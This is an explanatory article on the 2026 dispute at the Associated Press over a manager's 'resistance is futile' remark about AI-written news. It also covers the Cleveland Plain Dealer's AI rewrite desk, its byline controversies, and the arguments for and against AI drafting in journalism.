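# The Associated Press dispute over "resistance is futile" and AI-written news

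## What was said at the Associated Press

Staff at the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, argued over whether artificial intelligence should write news stories. Aimee Rinehart, the AP's senior product manager for AI strategy, told colleagues on Slack, a workplace messaging service, that resistance to AI was "futile" and that a great many editors would rather have an article by an AI system than one by a person. Some AP journalists answered angrily. Someone passed the messages to the news site Semafor, and its media editor, Max Tani (2026), published excerpts on 3 March 2026 in *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP*. The AP replied that the discussion did not reflect its overall position on AI.

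The excerpts are only a few sentences long. Tani found them telling because Rinehart had argued something that many media managers believe but few like to say aloud. That probably explains why such short excerpts spread so widely. Her exact claim and her basis for it are less clear, and much of the later argument depends on them.

### The AP and its customers

The Associated Press (AP) is a news agency, or wire service, which produces news mainly for other outlets to publish. A newspaper in Ohio with no reporter in Jakarta, for example, can run the AP's story from there. The AP began in the mid-19th century, when New York newspapers wanted to share the cost of reporting from outside their territory. It is a not-for-profit cooperative, as the newsletter News Machines notes, and its US member news organisations own it.

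Big newspaper companies once supplied most of the AP's revenue but now supply 10%, according to Bauder and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation*. Revenue from newspapers fell by a quarter in four years, and two of the largest American chains, Gannett and McClatchy, dropped the service in 2024. Broadcasters, digital outlets and technology companies now dominate the customer list, and revenue from technology companies tripled over the same four years. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed in 2023 to lease part of the AP's text archive. Google signed up in 2025 to carry AP news in its Gemini chatbot. The AP later announced a similar agreement with Apple in *AP news is now available through Siri AI* (2026).

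The AP sells news to local papers that can barely afford it, and earns a growing sum from companies that build AI systems. Rinehart's remarks were about the local papers. The journalists who read the remarks worked for an employer that was moving away from newspapers and would offer some of its US staff buyouts in April 2026.

### How a story gets written

A large language model is an AI system that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. When a user gives it an instruction and some material, such as a request for a 400-word news story and a page of interview notes, it produces new text one small piece at a time. The result usually reads fluently, but nothing in the process guarantees that it is true, and a model can produce a quotation that nobody said. ChatGPT and Gemini both run on language models.

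Reporters usually write their own stories. They go to the council meeting, phone people and read the documents, then write the story, deciding what comes first, which quotes to keep and what to leave out. An editor assigns the story and later questions, cuts and corrects the draft. In *More complex by the day* (2026), David Bauder, the AP's media writer, treats choosing how to tell a story as an integral part of the reporter's job.

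AI drafting means having a language model write the first full version of a story from material a reporter has gathered. An editor still checks the result, but the model chooses the opening and the order of the material. Using AI to transcribe a recording or translate a finished article leaves those choices with the reporter, and hardly anyone at the AP seems to have been arguing about those uses.

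AI drafting also raises the question of whose name belongs in the byline, which credits the writer and tells readers who is responsible for the story. The Sacramento Bee's owner uses an AI tool to repackage reporters' stories, and reporters there withhold their names from the results, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). "We don't want the public to think that we sign off on this," Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the Bee, told the magazine. The paper runs such pieces under an editor's name, with a note about AI assistance.

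### The exchange

The discussion at the AP began with a February 2026 column by Chris Quinn, editor of the Plain Dealer in Cleveland, Ohio. Quinn wrote about a candidate for a reporting fellowship who withdrew after learning that the job involved giving notes to an AI tool, which would do the writing. The column set off a heated argument among journalists. According to the American Press Institute's *Being ‘Team Human’ when talking about AI*, AP staff discussed it in a Slack channel about AI and local news. Tani printed their messages without times, so this section follows the order of his article.

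Rinehart began by writing that local newsrooms were "so strapped" financially that they were looking everywhere for help with making the news. "Advance Publications got there first, others will follow," she wrote, referring to the Plain Dealer's parent company. She then wrote "Resistance is futile," the line that made the headlines.

The phrase comes from the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb other species into a machine collective. *Manager at Associated Press Tells Journalists That Resistance to AI Is Futile*, Landymore's article at the technology site Futurism, cast Rinehart as the villain. No published excerpt shows whether she meant it as a joke. Alongside the sentences about Advance and strapped newsrooms, it looks like a forecast that lack of money will push local papers to copy Cleveland, whatever journalists think of it. Tani introduced it as a blunt message to the AP's own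 staff. His reading is not unfair, since they were certainly among her readers, but it is a bigger claim, because someone can believe that poor papers will adopt AI drafting without believing that the AP will, or that either of them should.

In Tani's paraphrase, she also suggested that a reporter could in future attend an event, collect quotes and put them into a language model, which would write the story. This would save the reporter time on stories he or she didn't much care about, a condition that limits the proposal to something like routine coverage. *AP Manager Rankles Staff by Saying ‘Resistance’ to AI Is ‘Futile’*, from the entertainment and media site TheWrap, omits that limit and says Rinehart believes reporters could do their jobs more effectively by letting models write from their notes.

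She made two claims about editors. She described conversations in which some editors had said they would like their reporters to report, and to have articles "at least pre-written by AI". She also generalised that "many — and I mean MANY — editors" favour "an AI-written article" over one by a human. The claims differ because a person may still rework a pre-written draft, whereas "an AI-written article" sounds finished. The excerpts don't include the number of editors, their names, or whether they worked at the AP, at local papers or somewhere else. Local papers seem the best guess, given the channel and her job.

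Her remaining point was about talent. "Reporting and writing are two different skill sets," she wrote, and finding both in one person was "rare — RARE". She attributed this to nobody, so it stands as her own opinion, like her forecast about Advance's imitators. This was a provocative thing to tell agency reporters, who do both for a living. Her argument also depends heavily on it. If few reporters write well, most newsrooms lose little by giving the writing to a machine. They could lose a lot if most reporters write well enough, or if reporters work out what a story is by writing it.

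Tani quoted two replies, both from AP staff whom he did not name. One reporter called the "dismissiveness and disdain" that colleagues had shown for human writing "insulting and abhorrent", and said good reporting and clear prose were "the lifeblood of journalism, not AI-written slop". The reporter accepted that "AI may be inevitable" but considered it disgraceful to belittle the people whose writing keeps the AP in existence. Judging by this reply, the reporter and the person being answered disagreed mainly about whether writing is a central skill of the job or something closer to packaging, and not much about whether AI would spread.

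The reporter addressed the complaint to "some of you", so other people in the channel had presumably written messages similar to Rinehart's. None of those messages has become public.

The second reply was more about who held power than about writing. Its writer felt that the people "hyping/guiding the decisions" on AI lived in "a totally different reality" from those who report every day.

### The AP's statement

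The AP told Semafor that a discussion among staff from different departments "doesn't reflect the overall position of the AP". It called itself an industry leader in setting AI standards that protect the role of journalists, and listed uses it allows: translation, summaries, transcription and content tagging (labelling stories by subject so computers can sort them).

TheWrap received a longer version, in which a spokesperson added that the AP exists to provide "accurate, nonpartisan, eyewitness reporting" from around the world, that its journalists "are as important as ever", and that customers and audiences deeply value their work.

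The AP did not deny in either version of its statement that the messages were genuine. It did not name Rinehart, and it took no position on whether editors want AI-written articles or whether reporting and writing belong together. Its list of permitted uses does not include writing stories, though the phrase "things like" leaves room for other uses. The statement could give an angry reporter some comfort, but the AP did not promise that AI will never draft its stories.

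Reactions outside the agency were less heated. The American Press Institute, which works with news organisations, objected mostly to how the message was delivered, and urged newsroom leaders to show respect for journalists' work when discussing AI. In Columbia Journalism Review's *How Journalists Can Make AI Work for Them* (2026), Stephen Adler, a former editor-in-chief of BusinessWeek who directs an ethics centre at New York University, called the reporters' feelings "totally understandable" but told them to get more comfortable with AI.

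### Rinehart's job and career

TheWrap pointed out that Rinehart did not work in the AP newsroom. A product manager decides what a tool should do and brings together the people who build and use it, but does not normally assign or edit stories. Tani described her as overseeing the AP's AI initiatives, and a biography from her time there, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Aimee Rinehart*, says she led projects to bring generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) into "news and operational workflows". She therefore worked on tools that reporters might use, but nothing published suggests that she could order anyone to use them.

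She had a background in journalism, though. In the late 1990s she was a web producer and night-shift editor at the New York Times, according to a profile by the Page Center, a Penn State institute that studies ethics in public communication. She later worked at the Wall Street Journal, the Overseas Press Club and Columbia University's journalism school. Before the AP she was deputy director of the New York bureau of First Draft, an organisation that helped newsrooms identify and check misinformation, and in 2018 she managed a project that tracked false claims around Brazil's elections.

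Her first AP post was programme manager of its Local News AI initiative. The initiative aimed to narrow the technology gap between national and local newsrooms, according to SXSW's *Aimee Rinehart*. It planned a national "scorecard" of AI readiness, free online courses, and advice to individual newsrooms on using AI in their operations. She was still programme manager when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, according to Northwestern University's *How Journalists Can Use AI Technologies to ‘Speak Truth to Power’*, and later moved to AI strategy.

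She had spent years talking to local newsrooms about AI, so she was well placed to hear what their editors wanted. But editors who deal with the manager of an AI programme are not a fair sample for her claim, because they are likely to be the keen or desperate ones.

Her earlier public remarks were much more cautious than the Slack messages. In the Local Media Association's *Five questions with AP's Aimee Rinehart* (2024), she borrowed another publisher's comparison of AI to an intern, a second pair of hands for tedious tasks. She told the Page Center, speaking of generative AI in news, that "the more I work with it, the less I think it's appropriate". Her example was a test story about Israel selling arms to Germany for the first time. The model's version sounded to her like a used-car salesman's pitch, with no sense of the history behind the sale. She thought AI could not capture the nuance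 of important stories and probably never would.

In the same interview, however, she complained about people who push a new technology to the edge and wait for the dust to settle. "That is not a competent posture to take," she said, which is more or less a politer version of "resistance is futile." Her two positions are consistent if her Slack comments were about routine stories, as Tani's paraphrase implies.

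Rinehart's remark at the South by Southwest conference in March 2025 is harder to reconcile with "MANY". According to News Machines, Rinehart said that many of the businesses the AP serves were telling it they did not want generative AI. Perhaps opinion shifted in a year, or perhaps the same editor can refuse machine-written copy from a supplier and still want a machine to write up notes from the paper's own reporters. In that case, the editor at least keeps control of the checking.

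Rinehart did not support the technology companies uncritically. Fordham University's *Aimee Rinehart* describes research she co-led on a language model for journalism that newsrooms would govern. The team interviewed journalists, editors and technologists. She also founded the Frontier Collective, a related project to build a model that journalists control. Its organisers argue that newsrooms now have to rely on AI tools whose makers violated copyright to create them. Rinehart was already using a Frontier Collective email address while her University of Wisconsin–Madison biography still listed the AP as her employer.

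### Gaps in the record

Everything public about the exchange comes from a leak. Nobody has published a full transcript, and the excerpts were selected at least twice, by whoever shared them and by Tani. They leave out the remarks Rinehart was answering and any replies she made to her critics. Later articles mostly repeat Semafor's quotations, so they add no independent confirmation. The AP commented on the discussion without disputing it, which is better evidence that the quotations are real.

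Accounts also differ on who could read the channel. Tani called the messages internal to the company. Adler described a Slack conversation "hosted by" the AP, and called it a "multi-newsroom chat" in *How Journalists Can Make AI Work for Them*, the edition of his article published by his own centre, the Ethics and Journalism Initiative. (The AP gives the centre in-kind support, which Adler disclosed.) The published evidence does not show which account is correct. If Adler is right, people from other newsrooms may have been reading, and Rinehart was partly addressing the kind of organisation she was describing. Her line about strapped local newsrooms would then sound less like a warning to AP reporters.

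No public reply by Rinehart is known. She has since left the AP. Semafor and TheWrap gave her AP title as current in early March 2026, but by August the University of Wisconsin–Madison had referred to that job in the past tense and introduced her as founder of the Frontier Collective. The Page Center's directory entry, *Aimee Rinehart*, still lists her at the AP, probably because nobody has updated it. No public source gives an exact date or a reason for her departure.

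## The Cleveland newsroom that uses AI to write up reporters' notes

In January 2026 the Plain Dealer, Cleveland's largest newspaper, and its website, Cleveland.com, began using AI to draft some of their local stories. Less than two months later, AP staff argued about the arrangement, which Rinehart had credited to Advance Publications.

The newsroom calls this its AI rewrite desk, after an old newspaper job. Reporters in the field used to phone in their facts and quotes, and a "rewrite man" at the office turned them into a story before the deadline. So newspapers have split reporting from writing before, though the writer was also a journalist.

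### A shrinking newsroom and its tools

The newsroom had about 400 people in the late 1990s and 71 in early 2026, according to its editor, Chris Quinn, in the Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026). More than a decade ago, the paper closed most of its bureaus outside the city and, as a result, lost much of its coverage of the surrounding towns.

In February 2023, Quinn had a model write an article on the Cleveland mayor's record, found the result lacking, and told readers the tools were "not close to being ready". By July 2024, his site was publishing AI-drafted versions of press releases on subjects such as a library's floral exhibit. Cleveland Scene, a local magazine, thought them readable and sometimes better than the site's usual rewrites.

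Other tools transcribe council meetings, search municipal websites for leads, fix typos and suggest headlines. Another turns the paper's podcasts into articles, which Quinn said drew more than 10 million page views in 2025. The rewrite desk did not contribute to that figure because it did not exist until January 2026.

The earlier AI tools turned up more stories than the editors had expected, and reporters ended up typing more than ever, according to *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), an article in Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). The rewrite desk was partly a way to handle the extra work. Quinn advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025 and hired Joshua Newman, who had covered the University of Texas for a news site in Austin. Leila Atassi, an editor who started at the paper as an intern two decades ago, oversees the experiment.

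### From notes to article

The desk mostly handles short, straightforward stories from Lorain, Lake and Geauga counties, outside Cleveland. Medina County joined them more recently, according to Slashdot's *Ohio Newspaper Removes Writing From Reporters' Jobs* (2026). Some of these stories are little more than a reworded press release. When a reporter has done interviews, the work goes like this:

1. The reporter types up the notes and quotes and sends them to Newman.
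2. Newman puts the material into an in-house version of ChatGPT, which the paper's parent company, Advance Local, supplies, and prompts it for a full article.
3. Newman reads the draft, checks it and edits it.
4. The reporter checks it again, particularly the quotes, and can change it.
5. The site publishes the story.

Neither CJR nor the Post printed any of Newman's prompts, which determine how much of a story is left to the model. Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County, told the Post that she still outlines her stories and chooses the news and the tone. If her outline goes into the prompt, ChatGPT supplies little more than the wording, but if Newman only asks for a news story based on some notes, the model also determines the opening and what gets left out.

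### The 41 cruisers

For example, Drown sent the rewrite desk her notes on Lorain County's leased patrol cars, and the desk helped turn the notes into a 600-word article. On 4 February 2026, the union for the county's sheriff's deputies announced that the county was more than $57,000 behind on lease payments. The leasing company, Enterprise Fleet Management, planned to repossess 41 of the cars the following Monday, the union said, and deputies had started clearing out their gear.

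*Could Ohio Sheriff's Office Face Repossession of 41 Cruisers?* (2026), a shorter Cleveland.com story that the police trade site Officer.com carried the next day, is probably a version of the same article. It relies on the union's press release and comments from David Moore, a county commissioner. Moore said Enterprise had agreed to leave the cars in service. He blamed how the sheriff had handled his own budget, and thought a phone call would have fixed things better than "a Facebook war". According to the story, the county had cut $7 million from its budget after voters rejected a sales tax increase. The story includes no comment from the sheriff or Enterprise.

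This is competent local news. Gina Chua, who directs a centre on journalism and AI at the City University of New York, told CJR that AI could plausibly write simple stories like this, though they would not win prizes. But even this story required an awkward choice about the opening. It begins with a "potential crisis" and cars that the company might take away, and leaves Moore's assurance to the second paragraph. A writer who trusted Moore could have begun with the county heading off the repossession. His assurance seems to have held, judging by Jalopnik's headline, *Sheriff Deputies Narrowly Avoid Getting 41 Squad Cars Repo'd By Enterprise*.

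Drown's description of her work suggests that the opening was hers, but nothing published confirms it. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, told the Post that current AI tools struggle to decide what a story's main point should be. Quinn replied that this is why he has a person directing the AI, and why people still write most of the paper's more complex stories. He said he was still working out how to divide the work between AI and people.

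### Quinn's column

Quinn explained all this to readers on 14 February in *Journalism schools are teaching fear of the future*, the column that AP staff later discussed. He blamed professors who tell students that AI is bad, rather than the applicant who had turned down the fellowship. He said one student after another at the National Association of Black Journalists convention in August 2025 had told him that their professors said this. "Journalism programs are decades behind," he wrote. He advised would-be journalists to study political science instead of journalism.

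He argued that the desk makes certain jobs "100 percent reporting". By "removing writing from reporters' workloads", he said, the paper had in effect given each of them an extra workday a week, which they spent on in-person interviews and coffee with sources. Atassi later gave CJR an example. The State of Ohio had been quietly assembling farmland in Lorain County to attract industry, and Drown used her time to sit at kitchen tables and ask families what the land meant to them.

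The account of the withdrawal comes only from Quinn, and other explanations are plausible. A beginner might turn down a reporting job with no writing because they want to learn to write, without any prompting from a professor. In The Objective's *It's healthy for student journalists to raise concerns about AI* (2026), an early-career journalist described a different pressure. Most reporting jobs they came across asked for knowledge of AI tools, and they wondered if they would eventually have to choose between getting a job and criticising the technology.

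Lionel Barber, a former editor of the Financial Times, called Quinn's position "beyond dumb". Phil Lewis, an editor at HuffPost, said an editor who encouraged "removing writing from reporters' workloads" should resign. Sam Allard, a reporter for Axios in Cleveland, defended the applicant for wanting to be a journalist rather than "an AI content farmer". The American Press Institute praised Quinn's openness but found his case against journalism schools anecdotal.

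People who teach or study journalism had more mixed views of Quinn. Kennedy (2026), in *An AI-boosting editor blasts j-schools as being out of touch*, said the column did not match his own school, Northeastern University. Northeastern gives its students access to Anthropic's Claude, but he and his colleagues generally forbid them to use AI for the writing itself, because writing is one of the main things they come to learn. He could accept the Cleveland method for a story about a house fire or a court hearing, but not for one that draws on many interviews. The media critic Jeff Jarvis defended Quinn, as long as people always check the output. Damon Kiesow of the Missouri School of Journalism wanted newsrooms to remember that "no" is often a rational answer to new technology.

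Most of these critics would accept some AI in a newsroom, but Quinn angered them by treating the first draft as a chore. Felix Simon, who researches AI and news at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, told the Post that the Plain Dealer was among the first mainstream newsrooms he knew of to automate writing systematically.

His neighbours had not followed him by then. Eddings (2026), in *‘Enhance, not create’*, surveyed news outlets in and around Cleveland that February for the public broadcaster Ideastream. The television station News5 said that it used AI to improve its journalism but not to create articles. Five other outlets, including the Elyria Chronicle-Telegram and the Medina Gazette, said they did not use AI at all but were drafting policies on it. Those two are small papers in counties that the rewrite desk covers, so they would be likely candidates for AI drafting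 if lack of money alone pushed newsrooms into it, as Rinehart's forecast seems to assume. Several larger outlets declined to discuss the subject, so the survey may understate AI use in the city's newsrooms.

### How many stories?

Atassi told CJR that reporters were producing the same number of stories a week as before the desk opened. Quinn told the Post that he now expected the reporters covering the outlying counties to file four stories a day with the help of AI.

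Four a day makes 20 in a five-day week, which is a lot for one person, even if many of the stories start as press releases. The two statements are compatible if those reporters were already filing at about that rate, which the earlier glut of typing makes more plausible than it sounds. Atassi may also have been describing what reporters actually produced, while Quinn was giving a target. But the Post's account makes the quota sound new, and a new quota is hard to reconcile with Quinn telling CJR that he was not trying to increase production. Story counts from before and after January would show whether production rose, but neither article has them.

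The extra workday is also management's estimate. For a reporter who files 20 stories a week, saving eight hours means saving 24 minutes a story, which is believable for short items if checking the drafts doesn't use up the time saved.

### What the staff say

"We fact-check everything," Quinn wrote in his column. Atassi gave more detail, telling CJR that the model sometimes makes things up and is most likely to get quotes wrong. Newman and the reporters look for such errors, and Atassi said that none had been published, though that can only cover errors somebody noticed. She was speaking in late February, after about six weeks of mostly simple stories, so this was a good start but a short record.

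Four current and former Plain Dealer journalists told the Post that the paper's growing reliance on AI had damaged quality and morale. One said the push intensified in 2025, when the newsroom got a paid version of ChatGPT and Quinn encouraged "unfettered use" of it. The same journalist said the AI-generated stories had minimal safeguards, despite management's claims. Quinn disputed this and said a reporter and an editor review every story AI drafts.

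The two sides may disagree partly because they are describing different things. The complaint goes back to 2025, before Newman arrived, when the site used other tools to produce its AI-written articles. The rewrite desk could well be more careful than what came before it. The critics in the Post's article did not identify a false story, and Quinn did not offer any record of the checks, so an outsider has little basis for choosing between them.

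Several complaints were about jobs and training. One person feared that the paper would become a "content farm" where younger journalists no longer learn on the job. Quinn suggested to CJR that new graduates could do the rewrite job to learn what makes a good story. Another person pointed out that the "busy work" Quinn wanted AI to do "used to be someone else's job". A third had tried to use the tools but was still criticized in an annual review for not using AI enough. Managers at the Plain Dealer therefore assess people on their use of AI, and a reporter who quietly ignores it takes a risk.

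Quinn says he does not want to replace journalists or reduce their number, and that AI income is helping him keep staff while other papers shrink. Drown praised the desk under her own name, while the four critics asked for anonymity because they feared retribution. They may also have felt exposed because the Plain Dealer's union newsroom ended in 2020, after layoffs and reassignments that Allard, in *No One's a Critic*, called the last stage of a "union-busting scheme". Because speaking openly was riskier for critics than for supporters, a count of named people on each side would be a poor guide to what the newsroom thinks.

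### Whose name goes on the story

According to CJR, a story from the rewrite desk normally carries only the reporter's byline. If the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release or a meeting transcript, the reporter shares the byline with the "Advance Local Express Desk". The Post found this shared byline on articles about an ice-carving festival and a pack of dogs that had been killing chickens. The articles ended with a note that AI tools had assisted and staff had reviewed the result.

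The Post understood that this note appeared on every article AI had drafted. CJR's account implies that it does not, and Quinn's comments to CJR suggest the same. He compared AI to Microsoft Excel and said the paper had never told readers when it used Excel on a story.

If CJR is right, the label depends on how much reporting a person did, not on who wrote the draft. A press release reworded by ChatGPT gets a label, but a story based on Drown's own interviews can appear under her name alone even when ChatGPT wrote the first version. This is consistent if one believes, as Quinn seems to, that a byline identifies who did the reporting. But many readers surely assume that the person named in the byline wrote the story, and with these stories they would have no way of learning otherwise.

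The paper used to label AI-drafted stories more clearly. The ones Cleveland Scene found in 2024 ran under the byline "Staff Reports", with a note that generative AI had produced the first draft. Labels can also disappear when other sites republish a story. Officer.com's version of the cruiser story has no byline and no mention of AI, regardless of what the original included.

### Cartoon videos and a borrowed byline

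In April 2026 Cleveland.com began posting AI-generated videos on social media. Mahadevan and Holan described two of them in the newsletter of the Poynter Institute, a journalism training organisation. In one, T.T., a talking, googly-eyed cartoon version of the city's Terminal Tower, presented an item about a baseball player's marriage proposal. In the other, animated versions of Quinn and his content director, Laura Johnston, chatted about laws on the minimum age for marriage. Neither video carried a notice that AI had made it.

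Instagram users called the videos weird, and some objected to the missing notice. Lindsey Wasson, a staff photographer at the AP, asked what the paper gained from "AI slop cartoon reporters" when it could put the real ones on camera. Quinn told Allard the paper lacked the resources to make videos any other way, which is similar to Rinehart's point about strapped newsrooms. Quinn dismissed the complaints as trolling and said what counted was whether people watched.

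The editor argued in his February column that AI should free journalists to do what it cannot, such as "make eye contact and build trust". The rewrite desk fits that argument better than the videos do, because a cartoon of the editor is an odd way to build trust.

In September, Cleveland.com published an Express Desk story about the departure of Cuyahoga County's law director under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, who covers government for the site and was on her honeymoon. Durbin wrote on X on 7 September that she "did not write or review a word of it" and that it did not draw on her past reporting. She asked, "Does Cleveland.com think they just own my name now?" Dupré (2026) reported in *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI* that the site removed her name and added a correction describing the byline as an error. Quinn called it "a simple mistake" caused by a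 miscommunication between editors, and said they had fixed it as soon as they saw her post.

He may well be right about the cause, and Durbin did not say the story was inaccurate. But in February Quinn had promised readers that "reporters get the final say", and here the reporter named on the story had no say. The editors found out from social media. Dynamics of Writing's *The Cleveland Plain Dealer’s AI department co-opted a staffer’s byline* (2026), a post on a journalism teacher's blog, argued that readers who trusted Durbin would now wonder whether she had written her other stories. The newspaper is particularly vulnerable to that doubt because on many of its AI-drafted stories, the reporter's name is the only sign that a reporter has checked the draft.

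## The arguments for AI drafting and for human writing

In the public excerpts from the AP's Slack channel, Rinehart made her points in a few lines, her critics answered in anger, and nobody wrote out a full argument. Editors, union officials and media writers have made the same points at greater length elsewhere, and their versions supply most of what the messages leave out.

### The case for AI drafting

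Rinehart, Quinn and others who share their view argue roughly as follows:

1. Local newsrooms no longer have the staff to cover their communities.
2. Gathering facts is the part of the job that only people can do.
3. Many good reporters write poorly or slowly, so writing keeps them from the work they do best.
4. A routine story has to be clear and correct but doesn't need style, and a language model can produce a usable draft.
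5. Rival newsrooms will use AI drafting anyway, and those that refuse will fall behind.

Therefore, newsrooms should let AI draft their routine stories, and reporters should spend the time on reporting.

Hardly anyone disputes that local papers are short of staff. In CJR's *The wireless telegraph changed journalism. AI will change it again* (2023), Rinehart said work there was "down to shoveling coal", because neighbouring papers had closed and fewer colleagues remained to help. *How the Associated Press is bridging the gap* (Gibbs, 2023) quotes her on a South Carolina reporter who covers five school boards, two of which meet at the same time. If an AI draft saved him an hour on writing up one of those meetings, he could spend it on a recording of the other.

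Quinn told Oremus and Nover (2026), in *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*, that if AI could do part of the job, he saw no reason not to let it. His best point is that in a place like Geauga County, where the Plain Dealer had lost much of its coverage, the alternative to a plain AI-drafted story is usually no story at all.

Gina Chua, the journalism and AI specialist who thought AI could write simple stories, used to be executive editor of Reuters, one of the AP's main rivals. In Nieman Reports, she described journalism as a chain of jobs: asking questions, gathering facts, adding analysis and context, creating the narrative, distributing it and engaging the audience. She said journalists put almost all their soul into the narrative, but a machine now does that job "better than most of us". She thinks journalists' value lies in asking questions, gathering facts and building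 communities.

Rinehart's claim that few people both report and write well has some support from newsroom experience. In AI Can't Write's *When should you really use AI in your writing?*, a former newspaper journalist recalls that the colleagues who most often wanted help with a draft were frequently the newsroom's best reporters. They had sources nobody else had, but they wrote slowly or didn't enjoy writing. This is one person's memory, and it shows only that some good reporters struggle with writing, not that people who do both well are "RARE".

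Fast Company's *AI can write now. What happens to reporters?* defends using AI for routine stories. It argues that many news reports only need to convey basic facts, and that reporters typically write them in AP style, the agency's widely used house rules, "which is essentially a formula". Adler, of the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, would let AI draft a sports recap or an earnings report, but never an investigation or a feature. "It writes, I check," he wrote. The AP itself began automating earnings reports in 2014, and Rinehart told Poynter (2021) that this gave its business reporters time for analysis. But company earnings come as structured figures, unlike a reporter's notes from a council meeting.

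Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of Axel Springer, the German company that owns Politico, Business Insider and the tabloid Bild, has given the most forceful warning about falling behind. In July 2025 he told employees worldwide that the company's future depended on everyone embracing AI (Darcy, 2025, *Axel Springer’s A.I. Edict*). Employees would have to explain themselves only when they had not used it, according to TheWrap's *CEO of Europe’s Largest Publisher Mandates AI Use in Newsrooms*. In early 2026 he repeatedly told staff at Business Insider and Politico that news organisations will almost certainly fail if they do not embrace AI, Tani reported.

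This forecast comes from a man who has already staked his company on it. It is also vaguer than it sounds, because a newsroom can use AI to transcribe interviews and search documents and still leave the writing to reporters. Supporters of AI often compare it with the internet. Rinehart told Gibbs that journalists were resisting AI with "all the same language" they had once used against the web. But newspapers went online, and the Plain Dealer still lost more than four-fifths of its newsroom. Adopting a technology that everyone else adopts may be necessary, but it has not been enough to keep a newspaper healthy.

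The argument also assumes that checking a draft is quicker than writing one, and that managers will let reporters keep the time they save. Chua's version doesn't depend on reporters gaining time. "We are not in the business of keeping journalists employed," she said; the business is public information. She compared journalists who put their jobs first to doctors who reject a tool that would improve public health because it would leave 80% of them unemployed. The comparison works only if AI drafting improves public information, which her opponents doubt.

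### The case for human writing

The NewsGuild, the national union to which the AP's own union belongs, began a campaign called "News, Not Slop" in December 2025. Its arguments and those of the AP reporters who answered Rinehart fit together like this:

1. A reporter works out what matters in a story while writing it.
2. Someone has to answer for every sentence, and a machine cannot.
3. Readers and customers pay for work by people.
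4. Employers will use the time that AI saves to cut jobs.

Therefore, reporters should go on writing their own stories, and newsrooms should use AI only to support them.

In NewsGuild-CWA's *Standing Up to Protect Journalism From AI Slop* (2025), ProPublica reporter Mark Olalde called AI "a tool that can support our work" but said it could not replace a person's ability to weigh the ethics of a story or relate to the people in it.

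The AP reporter who called clear writing part of journalism's "lifeblood" did not explain why, at least in the published excerpt. The newsletter writer brokenbottleboy, in *AI;DR*, replied to Quinn that reporters put their findings together and work out what they mean by writing. A reader of Kennedy's blog commented that if the 15th paragraph won't work, the trouble is probably in the tenth. If the writing as a whole won't work, the trouble is probably in the reporting, and if the reporting won't work, the idea was probably weak. On this view, difficulty with a draft is useful because it prompts the reporter to make more calls. A language model can cover a gap in the reporting with a smooth paragraph, and those calls are then never made.

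Many journalists who heard about the Cleveland arrangement felt it treated them as "mere stenographers", according to the American Press Institute. Supporters reply that newsrooms have long divided the work. Fast Company points out that when several reporters work on an article and one of them drafts it, nobody claims the others didn't report. The newsletter writer Alex Heath, who drafts with AI, denies in *AI Drafting My Stories?* that he skips the thinking. He says he only gets rid of the "very messy, painful, zero-to-one blank page". But he also says the AI produced a couple of his columns almost without his help, and it is hard to see how he did much of the thinking for those.

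The accountability argument is partly about fairness to reporters. A chatbot cannot be held accountable for its errors, as Adler noted, so the blame goes to whoever used it. TheWrap reported that Ars Technica, a technology site, fired a reporter in the week of the AP dispute after he inadvertently published fabricated quotes while using AI. The writer Jim Vorel, quoted by the American Press Institute, complained that the people in charge show no real concern for "the liability that AI can pose" to writers.

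Quinn would answer that his reporters check every draft and can change it. Editors have always taken responsibility for sentences they did not write, so a person can vouch for a sentence without having written it. But an editor who doubts a reporter's sentence can ask the reporter how they know it is true. If a model wrote the sentence, the reporter has to check it against the notes, and a tired reporter may not do that for every line.

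The AP said in its statement that its customers and audiences deeply value its journalists' work. Tameez (2026) reported in *How the U.S.’s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught* that in November 2026 the NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, urged publishers not to "lean into the very unpopular thing" and to focus on people who tell stories. The technology site 404 Media argued that the only sensible AI business strategy is for journalists to show audiences that they are human beings doing work worth supporting. Jaźwińska, discussing a similar appeal by Wired's editor, Katie Drummond, wondered whether audiences care enough to keep journalism afloat. Her doubt is reasonable, since people can prefer human work and still not pay for it. The AP's direct customers are also mostly other organisations, so Rinehart's claim about what "MANY" editors want directly challenges this part of the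 argument.

The fear of job cuts has precedents. In June 2023, when Bild planned to cut several hundred jobs, its publisher, Axel Springer, told staff that it would part with colleagues whose tasks AI or other automated processes now performed, Fortune (2023) reported. In 2025, Business Insider announced that it would lay off about 21% of its staff while going "all-in" on AI, according to The Daily Beast. The Business Insider case is weaker evidence that AI leads to job cuts, because the chief executive, Barbara Peng, also blamed a steep fall in web traffic.

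Jeff Jarvis, who defended Quinn, replied that job losses are "happening anyway", and Quinn says that AI helps him pay for staff. Both may be right, but neither answer removes the fear of job losses. A publisher that needs to save money can cut jobs more easily once AI has taken over some of the work, even if AI didn't cause the shortage. Quinn also says he doesn't want to cut jobs, but that is only an editor's assurance, and the NewsGuild wants protection in contracts.

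The American Press Institute's own criticism was more limited. It wanted newsroom leaders to discuss AI with "a heavy dose of respect" for what journalists do, which one of its engineers called being "Team Human", but it did not reject AI drafting. A manager could meet that demand by being polite, but the institute's earlier complaint about Quinn is harder to answer. In a column that CJR quoted, the institute wrote that he had "failed to explain to readers how using AI improves the journalism". Quinn's column was mostly about how AI freed up his reporters' time, and readers have little reason to care about that unless the stories get better. Atassi's example of Drown at the farmers' kitchen tables is the sort of evidence the institute wanted, but it is only one example.

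The two sides agree more than the tone of the Slack messages suggests. Rinehart had in mind stories that reporters don't much care about, and critics such as Kennedy would let AI write up a house fire. That compromise would be a problem for beginners, who learn to write by covering stories like house fires. Fast Company, which is broadly sympathetic to Quinn, asks how junior staff will improve without writing stories every day, but doesn't offer an answer.

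### Tani's objection: the wrong use of AI

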